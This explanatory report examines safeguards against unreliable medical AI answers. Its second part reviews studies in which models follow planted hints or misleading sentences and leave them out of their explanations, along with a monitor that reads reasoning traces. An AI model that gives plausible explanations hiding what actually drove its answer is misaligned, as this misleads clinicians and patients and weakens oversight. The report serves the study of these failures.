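# Citation, abstention and human review as controls on unreliable medical AI reasoning

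## What problem are these controls meant to solve?

Doctors, nurses and patients now put millions of medical questions to large language models, which are programs that produce written answers to written questions. The models usually give reasons for their answers. These reasons tend to read well but often have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so a reader cannot tell good answers from bad ones by judging the explanation. Four safeguards are meant to limit the harm without relying on the explanation. The system can search medical sources before it answers, cite those sources, and decline to answer when its confidence is low, and a clinician can check the answer before anyone acts on it.

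### How a language model answers a medical question

A model handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, adds one of the more likely pieces to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers adjust these in training, first so that the model predicts existing text well, and later so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic graders. This basic procedure does not include looking up facts. If the name of a certain antibiotic often follows the words "urinary infection in pregnancy" in the training text, the model will tend to produce that name there, which is correct only if the common answer is correct.

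Most current models write out step-by-step text before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and many providers hide it from users. Each step becomes part of the input for later steps, which is why a trace can improve results on hard questions. The visible response is the answer and explanation shown to the user. Both the trace and the explanation are generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces either to match the computation behind the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of three commercial models on medical questions, repeats earlier researchers' warning against treating a chain of thought as human-like reasoning at all.

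### Who is asking

Clinicians use reference tools built for the profession, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer from the medical literature. They also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many use both kinds of product. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

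The best usage count is for OpenEvidence. In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a study of 952,008 clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians. From January 2024 to June 2026, they asked the tool roughly 271 million questions, and monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Three of the study's authors work for the company, and the data don't show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

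Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the questions clinicians asked OpenEvidence concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where the clinician is least able to check the answers. Emergency medicine had the highest share. Research on medical AI has mostly tested other tasks. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

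Other figures for doctors are rougher. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Much of that use is for paperwork, though nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care. Estimates of how many US doctors use OpenEvidence differ. Spichak gives a company figure of 40%, while Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News figure of about 65% for April 2026.

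Patients also use chatbots for health questions. In June 2026, 34% of US adults used them for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Speed was a motive for 28% of adults. Some of these uses bear on medical decisions. Pew found that 20% of adults use chatbots to help understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported a similar total in March, 32% over the past year. OpenAI now has a dedicated space in ChatGPT where users can share their medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

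### A question about an antibiotic

An invented case will help distinguish these controls. A clinician asks a model which antibiotic to use for a urinary infection in pregnancy, but does not say how many weeks pregnant the patient is. The model recommends nitrofurantoin, explaining that the drug acts in the urine and that doctors have long prescribed it to pregnant women. It links to the guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

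For much of pregnancy this is a good answer. NICE lists nitrofurantoin as the first choice for a lower urinary infection (one confined to the bladder) in pregnant women, normally as 100 mg twice a day for seven days. But the same entry warns against using it at term, because it may cause haemolysis, the breakdown of red blood cells, in the newborn. The US drug label, RemedyRepack's *Macrobid (Nitrofurantoin Capsules, USP)(monohydrate/macrocrystals)* (2026), attributes this risk to immature enzyme systems in the newborn's red cells. It rules out the drug from 38 to 42 weeks, during labour, and when labour is about to start.

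The sources differ on when to avoid nitrofurantoin in late pregnancy. *Lower UTI in Pregnancy*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), tells prescribers to avoid it after 36 weeks, while the NICE entry gives no week. The Irish warning therefore covers a patient at 37 weeks, but the American one does not unless her labour is imminent. According to MotherToBaby, an information service on medicines in pregnancy, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists considers nitrofurantoin reasonable in the first trimester when other medication is not available. The evidence for caution in the first trimester looks weak. *First-Trimester Antibiotic Use for Urinary Tract Infection and Risk of Congenital Malformations* (2025), a cohort study of 71,604 pregnancies, put the risk of malformation with nitrofurantoin at 1.12 times that with β-lactams, a common comparison group of antibiotics, with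 a margin of error from 1.00 to 1.26. The study reported no elevated risk.

So the clinician left out the gestational age, which determines the answer. Nitrofurantoin is the standard choice at 20 weeks, but all three sources advise against it at 39 weeks. NICE's alternatives are then cefalexin or, if a urine culture shows that the bacteria are susceptible, amoxicillin. If the patient is at 39 weeks, the model has made an error of commission by recommending something inappropriate. It has also made an error of omission by dropping the warning, which the patient needs.

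### Correct, plausible, faithful, supported

People who praise or criticise a medical answer often treat four different properties as if they were one. An answer can have any one of them without the other three, and the table gives an invented example of each case.

| Property | Meaning | An answer with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The recommendation is right for this patient. | At 20 weeks, the model recommends nitrofurantoin. It claims that the drug is a standard cure for kidney infections, which a doctor would know to be false and which had no part in producing the answer. The link leads to guidance for men. |
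| Plausible explanation | The reasons convince a reader. | At 39 weeks, the model recommends nitrofurantoin with a fluent paragraph on its safety in pregnancy. What tipped the output was a remark in the question that a colleague favours the drug. The link leads to guidance for women who are not pregnant. |
| Faithful explanation | The stated reasons reflect what led the model to its answer, right or wrong. | At 39 weeks, the model recommends nitrofurantoin and gives the colleague's preference as its only reason. That is a true account of the output and no medical argument. The link leads to an unrelated page. |
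| Supported citation | The source backs the specific statement to which it is attached. | At 39 weeks, the model recommends nitrofurantoin and links the statement that NICE lists it as first choice in pregnancy to the NICE table, which does list it. The reasons around the link contradict each other, and none of them led to the answer. |

Afolabi and colleagues worry most directly about wrong answers with persuasive rationales, but they also point out that a correct answer can rest on spurious reasoning. This is a problem even though the patient gets the right drug. A model that recommends nitrofurantoin at 20 weeks of pregnancy only because the name commonly follows the question will also recommend it at 39 weeks, when it is no longer the right choice.

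A real citation can still mislead. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies of that tool, found no invented references but found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that JAMA ran beside its usage study said that a reference does not guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

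Of the four properties, plausibility is the only one a reader can judge from the screen. Checking citation support means opening the source, and checking correctness requires the patient's facts and a standard to compare against. Users can't check faithfulness, because testing it takes experiments on the model, such as removing a stated reason from the question to see whether the answer changes. In the tests by Afolabi and colleagues, the answer changed about one time in ten. The four safeguards are meant to stop a bad answer from doing harm even when the explanation is worthless as evidence, and none of them makes the explanation faithful.

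### Where each control acts, and how it can miss

Retrieval acts earliest, before the model starts its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question. This is meant to prevent answers based on outdated or missing knowledge. In the antibiotic case, the search could find the NICE entry with its warning about term, and the model could include the warning in its answer. But search systems often cut documents into short passages, which may separate the dose from the warning. The clinician's question doesn't mention late pregnancy, so a passage about it may rank too low to reach the model. The model may also receive the whole entry and still leave out the warning. Even a search that works well can't find this patient's week of pregnancy in a guideline.

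The system attaches citations to statements as the model writes or just afterwards. They are meant to expose invented or unsupported claims by giving the reader a source to check. A clinician who follows the link will find the words "avoid at term" right next to the dose, but one who is reassured just by seeing a NICE link will miss them. An automatic checker might do no better, because the usual measure, citation support, covers only the statements an answer contains. The statement that NICE lists nitrofurantoin as first choice in pregnancy passes that test, even though the answer omits the warning about use at term.

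Abstention means withholding a definite answer, whether the system says that it does not know, asks for missing information, or passes the case to a person. It is meant to prevent confident guesses. Here, the best response is to ask how many weeks pregnant the patient is, or to give separate answers for mid-pregnancy and term.

A model might not do so. Most pregnant patients are not at term, so nitrofurantoin is the usual answer in the text the model learned from. The model may therefore be confident in that answer, and a system that abstains only when confidence is low may let it through. Handler describes tests of reasoning under uncertainty in which AI systems tended to commit strongly to an answer even when ambiguity was high. But abstaining could delay treatment, and NICE recommends an immediate antibiotic prescription for pregnant women with these infections. Researchers measure this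 trade-off using coverage, which is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those it answers. A system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. A stricter threshold for answering should lower selective risk, but it will also lower coverage.

Clinician review, a check by a qualified health professional before the output affects care, is the last chance to catch an error. In this case the reviewer has an advantage over the software, because the week of pregnancy is in the notes or the patient can supply it. An obstetrician would probably spot the problem at once. An emergency doctor who asked the model because the rule was unfamiliar would know the week but not the warning. If retrieval worked, the model has the warning but lacks the week, so the review succeeds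 only if someone puts the two facts together.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Handler reports that in several studies clinicians followed incorrect AI recommendations even when the errors were detectable. Accepting a model's wrong advice is called over-reliance, and an example would be prescribing nitrofurantoin at 39 weeks of pregnancy because the model recommended it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice, as when a model correctly recommends the drug at 20 weeks but a doctor refuses it because of a half-remembered warning about pregnancy.

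All this assumes that a clinician is present. Handler notes that tools that deal directly with patients operate without professional oversight when decisions are made. Suppose a woman who is 39 weeks pregnant has nitrofurantoin left over from an earlier infection and asks a chatbot whether it is safe in pregnancy. She may get the same answer as the clinician did, with nobody there to ask how many weeks pregnant she is.

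## How often does a medical model's stated reasoning misrepresent how it reached its answer?

A clinician can check a drug dose against a guideline, but finding out how a model reached its answer takes experiments on the model. These experiments show that stated reasons are often a poor guide to what influenced the answer. They don't yield a single error rate, and the results depend heavily on which text the researchers examine. In one study, reasoning traces mentioned a planted influence more than 80% of the time, while the visible responses to the same questions often left it out.

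### Removing a stated reason

If a model says it chose a diagnosis because of the patient's silver hair, hiding the silver hair should at least sometimes change the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues ran this test with ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first answered a question and listed up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. For each reason in turn, the researchers replaced its quotation with "REDACTED", asked the question again, and compared the two answers.

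The main measure, causal density, is the share of a question's reasons that changed the answer when removed, averaged over all questions. It was 10% for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude.

A reason can contribute to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, so the study does not establish that nine in ten stated reasons played no part. One of its questions describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times because of his infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells point to the diagnosis. A paediatrician who had truthfully cited the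 infections as a reason would still give the same answer after the redaction.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a model reaches the same result by several internal routes, so that when one is blocked, another takes over. In their view, a step that makes no difference to the conclusion still doesn't explain it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their test sets only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter, because it removes one reason at a time and misses reasons that work together.

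Removing reasons did more harm than good overall, as one would expect if the models had actually used some of them. The study also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares two rates with very different denominators. For ChatGPT, 31% of removals on questions it had first answered wrong made the answer right, and 5% of removals on questions it had first answered right made the answer wrong. The first group had only eight questions, while the second had 92. Over all 100 questions, removals lowered average accuracy from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. For Claude, the study's main text gives a drop of one point, but its detailed results show a fall from 86% to 78%.

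Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, most of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). They took 150 MedQA questions and removed clinical concepts that the model had named as key factors. About 23% of the concepts changed the answer when removed, ranging from 13% to 33% across models. The 23% figure may be imprecise because it is unclear how some of the concepts could be removed from a question. In the worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causal were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are conclusions about the case, not findings in it.

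The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones, and it was lower on easy questions. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the model takes shortcuts, matching a familiar pattern and then producing a plausible justification. Redundancy could also produce this pattern, because a question is often easy when several findings point to the same answer, and then no single finding is essential. Removing several reasons at once would help separate the two explanations, and Afolabi and colleagues propose this as future work.

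*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for grading medical models, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field. It calls the study by Afolabi and colleagues the closest thing to a partial solution, but notes that the study is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

### Changing the clinical facts

Researchers can also change a fact and check whether the reasoning deals with the new one. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reasons that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly picks it.

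The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" and asked again. Chronic mountain sickness is a different condition that develops over years of living at high altitude. The change had no visible effect on the model's reasoning or answer. The model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the acute condition, and again chose acetazolamide.

The chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits after which the reasoning doesn't mention the new fact and the answer stays the same. Xu and colleagues calculated it from 10,615 edits that changed a patient's age or sex, negated a symptom ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or reversed a word for severity. The results fall into four groups.

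| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% (the chain-decoupling rate) | 16.6% |

The 72.9% covers only 11 of the 14 models tested, because the researchers stored only the answers, not the reasoning, from the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The 72.9% figure is less bad than it sounds, because most of the edits gave the models no good reason to change their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither clinician found that the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. That percentage is generous because it includes questions the clinicians found ambiguous, and they often disagreed about which those were. Still, in most cases a competent doctor could have given the same answer before and after the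 edit. An unchanged answer is therefore no evidence of a fault, and the only evidence of one is that the reasoning didn't mention the new fact.

That failure is clear in the mountain-sickness example, because the reasoning contradicts the question. But the rate also includes cases where the reasoning just doesn't mention the edited detail. For example, an edit might change the age of a patient with a textbook heart attack from 45 to 75. The right answer may well be the same, and a short explanation might reasonably leave out the age, but the case would still count as decoupled.

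Xu and colleagues call 72.9% a conservative lower bound because their word-matching rule tends to find mentions where there are none. A second count, in which a language model judged the meaning of the text, gave 74.3%. This is good evidence of how often the reasoning left out the new fact, but it doesn't show how often the reasoning should have included it, which a reader would need to know before calling the explanation misleading.

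Two other tests in the same study avoid this problem. In one, the researchers damaged the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a number, and then let the model finish. Accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. The model could still see the question, though, so it could have worked out the answer again. In the other test, nine open-weight models answered with and without written reasoning, and the median difference was 0.4 points in favour of no reasoning.

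*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a much larger scale. The study gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as patient records and online consultations, and 86.3% of the models scored lower when told to reason step by step. The stronger models lost relatively little. If a model does as well or better without its written reasoning, it is hard to argue that the reasoning produces the answer. This seems better evidence than the decoupling rate, at least for questions that a model can answer from memory. Barez and colleagues note the view that on harder problems, models need the written steps to reach the answer at all.

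The choice of models also limits how far the 72.9% rate applies to tools in clinical use. None of the 11 models has more than 14 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and some are poor at medicine. Two of them wrote only about 21 words of reasoning on average, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the rate is 68.5%. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, had a rate of 51%. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but this does not make it reliable, because its accuracy was 24% and its answers often changed when its reasoning had not mentioned the edit.

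The two clinicians reviewed 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer, and both judged the change harmful in ten. In one of the ten, a model downgraded a patient with apparent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic details.

Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean that the reasoning doesn't drive the final answer. They treat this as a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which requires that the reasoning misdescribe what did drive the answer.

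### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation misdescribes the cause of its answer by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

Afolabi and colleagues did this with the same 100 questions and three models. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13% respectively. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in any explanation from ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude's explanations mentioned it in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, but Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not the explanation mentioned it. When the hint was correct, Claude's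 explanations never mentioned it.

These results may overstate the problem. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and keyword searches can miss an indirect mention. A line labelled "hint" also looks like an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. But real questions often contain similar cues, such as a diagnosis named in a referral letter or a remark that a colleague favours a certain drug.

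A less obvious cue had almost no effect. After the researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. Barez and colleagues describe earlier tests of this kind in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36%, so newer models may be less affected by this cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are uncertain partly because of the scoring, as three ways of classifying the same explanations gave results up to 12.9 points apart. A separate keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers.

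The same gap appears in medicine. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) gave three models 8,627 exam-style questions with one misleading sentence at the end. In one version, the sentence made a false clinical claim, for example that new guidelines had shortened the period needed to diagnose mania. In the other, it asserted that a wrong option was correct. Two of the models, the small R1-14B and OpenAI's large open-weight gpt-oss-120b, show their full reasoning traces. OpenAI withholds the trace of the third, its commercial model GPT-5.4.

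The bare assertion misled the models more often than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 49% of cases with the bare assertion, 21% with the false evidence and 5% with no added sentence. R1-14B was the most easily misled, at 73% with the bare assertion and 63% with the false evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority such as a guideline raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while the same assertion attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

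To see whether the models disclosed the influence, Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 1,153 of the questions, all with sentences that named no source. The models mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of their traces and 7% to 90% of their visible responses, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The bare assertion misled the models most, and they mentioned it least in their responses. GPT-5.4 left it out of 87% of its responses, and 61% of those had adopted the wrong answer.

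Even the higher disclosure figures need careful interpretation, because the study counts repeating a false clinical claim as disclosure, even if the model presents the claim as its own medical knowledge. A reader who sees "the guidelines now require only five days" in a response isn't told that the sentence came from the question. The standard is stricter for the bare assertion, where the text has to refer to the assertion itself.

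Such sentences can appear without an attacker. Linzmayer and Elhadad point to diagnostic errors that staff copy from one progress note to the next until they read like established history. A search system can also give the model a false or conflicting document.

### Does leaving out an influence make an explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It need not report every internal computation. By this definition, an explanation is unfaithful if it presents a chain of clinical reasoning when a planted hint decided the answer, however sensible that reasoning may be.

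Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may still be accurate about other factors that influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on general-knowledge and science questions. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful according to the hint test, but many of the same explanations passed other tests. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that could be tested contained a step that affected the answer, since the answer changed when the researchers trained the model to unlearn that step.

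They also asked the models for many explanations of the same answer, because an explanation that left out the hint might include it on another attempt. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The other two stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in formatting or metadata the extra attempts hardly helped. This is some evidence that the explanations were incomplete, but it isn't much use to a doctor, who reads only one.

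A better argument is that a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the answer suggested by a misleading sentence without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the suggested answer therefore had to come from the partial trace.

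The planted answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the trace when it was supported by false clinical evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through when it was merely asserted. In these cases, the false evidence or assertion influenced the final answer through the trace. The late rise after a bare assertion is harder to interpret, however, because any trace reaches an answer near its end and the study had no ordinary traces for comparison.

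Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that leaving a hint out of an explanation doesn't prove the stated reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. But the omission can still matter in a clinic. Suppose a model recommends a drug because an old note says the patient tolerated it, and its explanation discusses only the drug's effectiveness. Each statement about effectiveness may be true, and may even have contributed to the recommendation. The clinician still doesn't learn about the note, which is what needed checking.

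The two sides also disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues want to keep using it for communication and monitoring, but object to relying on it without further checks. Such reliance seems to be common in medical research. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, 35 concerned medical AI, and 14 of those relied on the stated reasoning as an account of how the model works.

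### What is left for a clinician to inspect

Incomplete reasoning can still show that something went wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this by using a second, weaker model as a monitor. They gave it a clean version of the case with either the trace or the visible response, and it scored how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of answers to clean questions would trigger a false alarm, then counted how many corrupted answers the monitor flagged.

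| What the monitor read | Caught with general instructions | Caught with added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 9% | 23% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

The guidance described typical signs of outside influence, such as deferring to a guideline that isn't in the case. The 78% would probably be lower on new data, because the researchers tested the guidance on the same data they had studied to write it. The 46% doesn't have that problem, and it is still far above the 18% that the monitor achieved from any response with general instructions. But with general instructions, the monitor did no better on R1-14B's traces than on its responses.

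The clean copy of the case also made the monitor's job easier. The monitor could spot a false claim in the reasoning because the claim was absent from that copy. In a hospital, if someone has copied a wrong diagnosis into the record, the monitor would probably see the same record as the model.

Suppose misleading context has corrupted 50 of 1,000 answers. At the rates in the table, a guided monitor with access to gpt-oss-120b's traces would catch 39 of them, while one limited to GPT-5.4's responses would catch about ten. Each would also raise around 48 false alarms.

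The providers of leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so hospitals and doctors who use those models see only the response. The provider could run a monitor on the hidden trace, but clinicians can't, and they can't tell from a clean-looking response whether a monitor would have flagged the trace. Citations don't show how the system reached its answer either, since it can add them afterwards. Access to the trace would help software more than a busy doctor, because traces are long. R1-14B's had a median length of more than 10,000 characters, which is several pages for a single multiple-choice question.

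The clinician can then judge the response only by its quality, and Afolabi and colleagues have some evidence on how well people do this. They had each of their three models briefly answer 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated the answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which.

| Average rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
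|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (physicians; lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians rated the three models almost equally logical but not equally accurate, so the logic of an answer was a poor guide to its medical accuracy. The lay people trusted all three models about equally. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, but the physicians rated those answers the least accurate and least complete.

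This was a small study, and agreement among the raters was only moderate. A cap on the length of Claude's answers may have lowered its completeness scores. The ratings don't directly measure faithfulness.

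## Does giving the model medical sources make its answers better?

Giving a model medical sources does not reliably improve its answers. When researchers added a standard document search to two language models, both gave slightly worse answers, apparently because most of the passages the search found were irrelevant. A better search helped weaker models but not the two strongest ones in the test. Some commercial tools that search the medical literature do very well, but studies disagree on whether these tools beat general chatbots, and no study shows how much of their performance comes from the search.

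### Five steps from question to answer

For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 published studies and built a typical retrieval system. The system works in five steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

The builders first assemble an index by choosing a collection of documents, cutting it into passages, and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Kim and colleagues used 23.9 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, along with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. An index may lack the document needed to answer a question, or hold an outdated version of it.

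The system then turns the user's question into a search query, in this case by using the question as written. This can miss the right passage if the question leaves out the information needed to find it. For example, an exam question may describe a patient's symptoms without naming the disease that the useful passage is about.

Next, the system also converts the query into numbers and ranks the passages by how close they are to it. A passage can be close to the query because they share a topic, even if it doesn't help to answer it. A passage on how common urinary infections are in pregnancy could outrank the one that warns against nitrofurantoin at term.

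In this case, the system passes only the 16 highest-ranked passages to the model. If it passes too few, the warning may not be among them, but if it passes many, most are likely to be irrelevant.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. It may overlook a relevant passage or misuse an irrelevant one. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but did not examine its safety. In another case, a user asked whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. The small model Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

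### What the experts found

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were exam-style cases. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers.

Eighteen medical experts, half of them still students, made 80,482 judgements. For each question, they used a list of about ten facts that an adequate answer must contain. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of those facts, even partly.

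Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages met that standard, or three to four per question. For 31% of the questions, none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. Coverage was higher for patients' questions (53.6%) than for exam cases (27.8%), probably because exam cases require some reasoning to work out what to look up.

The models then made poor use of the passages they received. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant ones and Llama about a quarter, and more than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant.

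Residents and fellows graded the answers without knowing which ones the system had produced using retrieval. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when the system used retrieval.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 (from 68.0% to 62.0%) | −1.0 (from 39.5% to 38.5%) |
| Answers containing every required fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Share of statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
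| Share of required facts covered | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Accuracy on 308 exam questions | −0.6 (from 71.1% to 70.5%) | −3.6 (from 49.4% to 45.8%) |

GPT-4o's fall from 68% to 62% means that 12 more of its 200 answers contained a false statement. This is the largest change in the table, partly because one false statement fails a whole answer. The graders agreed only moderately on which statements were true, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but all ten changes are in the same direction.

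Retrieval can make a model leave out a fact it would have given from memory if the retrieved documents don't contain that fact. Kim and colleagues looked at the required facts that the search had failed to find. Llama covered 46.7% of these facts without retrieval but only 39.4% with it, and GPT-4o fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. Similarly, a model that would have mentioned the warning about nitrofurantoin at term might leave it out if the search returned only passages about the dose.

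When the search found support for a fact and the model cited it, coverage rose by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Llama. This is weaker evidence that good passages help, because a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it.

### A better search

To improve the query, Kim and colleagues then had the model draft an answer from memory and searched with that draft instead of the original question. A draft answer to an exam case will usually name a disease, which makes passages about that disease easier to find. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a small model on the experts' judgements and had it filter the top 256 results. If the filter removes every passage, the model answers without documents.

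They tested nine models on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy, starting with the weakest model.

| Model | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
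| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Every model did better with the repaired search than with the standard one. Compared with no search, the repaired search added 6.6 points for the weakest model and almost nothing for GPT-4o, while the two strongest models scored about a point lower. GPT-5.4's drop is within the margin of error.

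Harder cases gave a similar result. On 1,278 published cases from JAMA's Clinical Challenge series, standard retrieval cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and repaired retrieval brought it back to 84.4%. Llama-3.1-8B gained five points from repaired retrieval. On 2,019 real dermatology records, it ranked a documented diagnosis first 10.5 points more often with repaired retrieval than with none, compared with a gain of 8.2 points from standard retrieval.

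Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what is in textbooks and published cases, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. If so, the result may not hold for information that a model can't have learned, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's notes. Access to such information is the main reason to use retrieval in medicine, but the benchmarks contain little of it. Kim and colleagues also tested only systems that search once. A system that reads the first results and searches again might do better.

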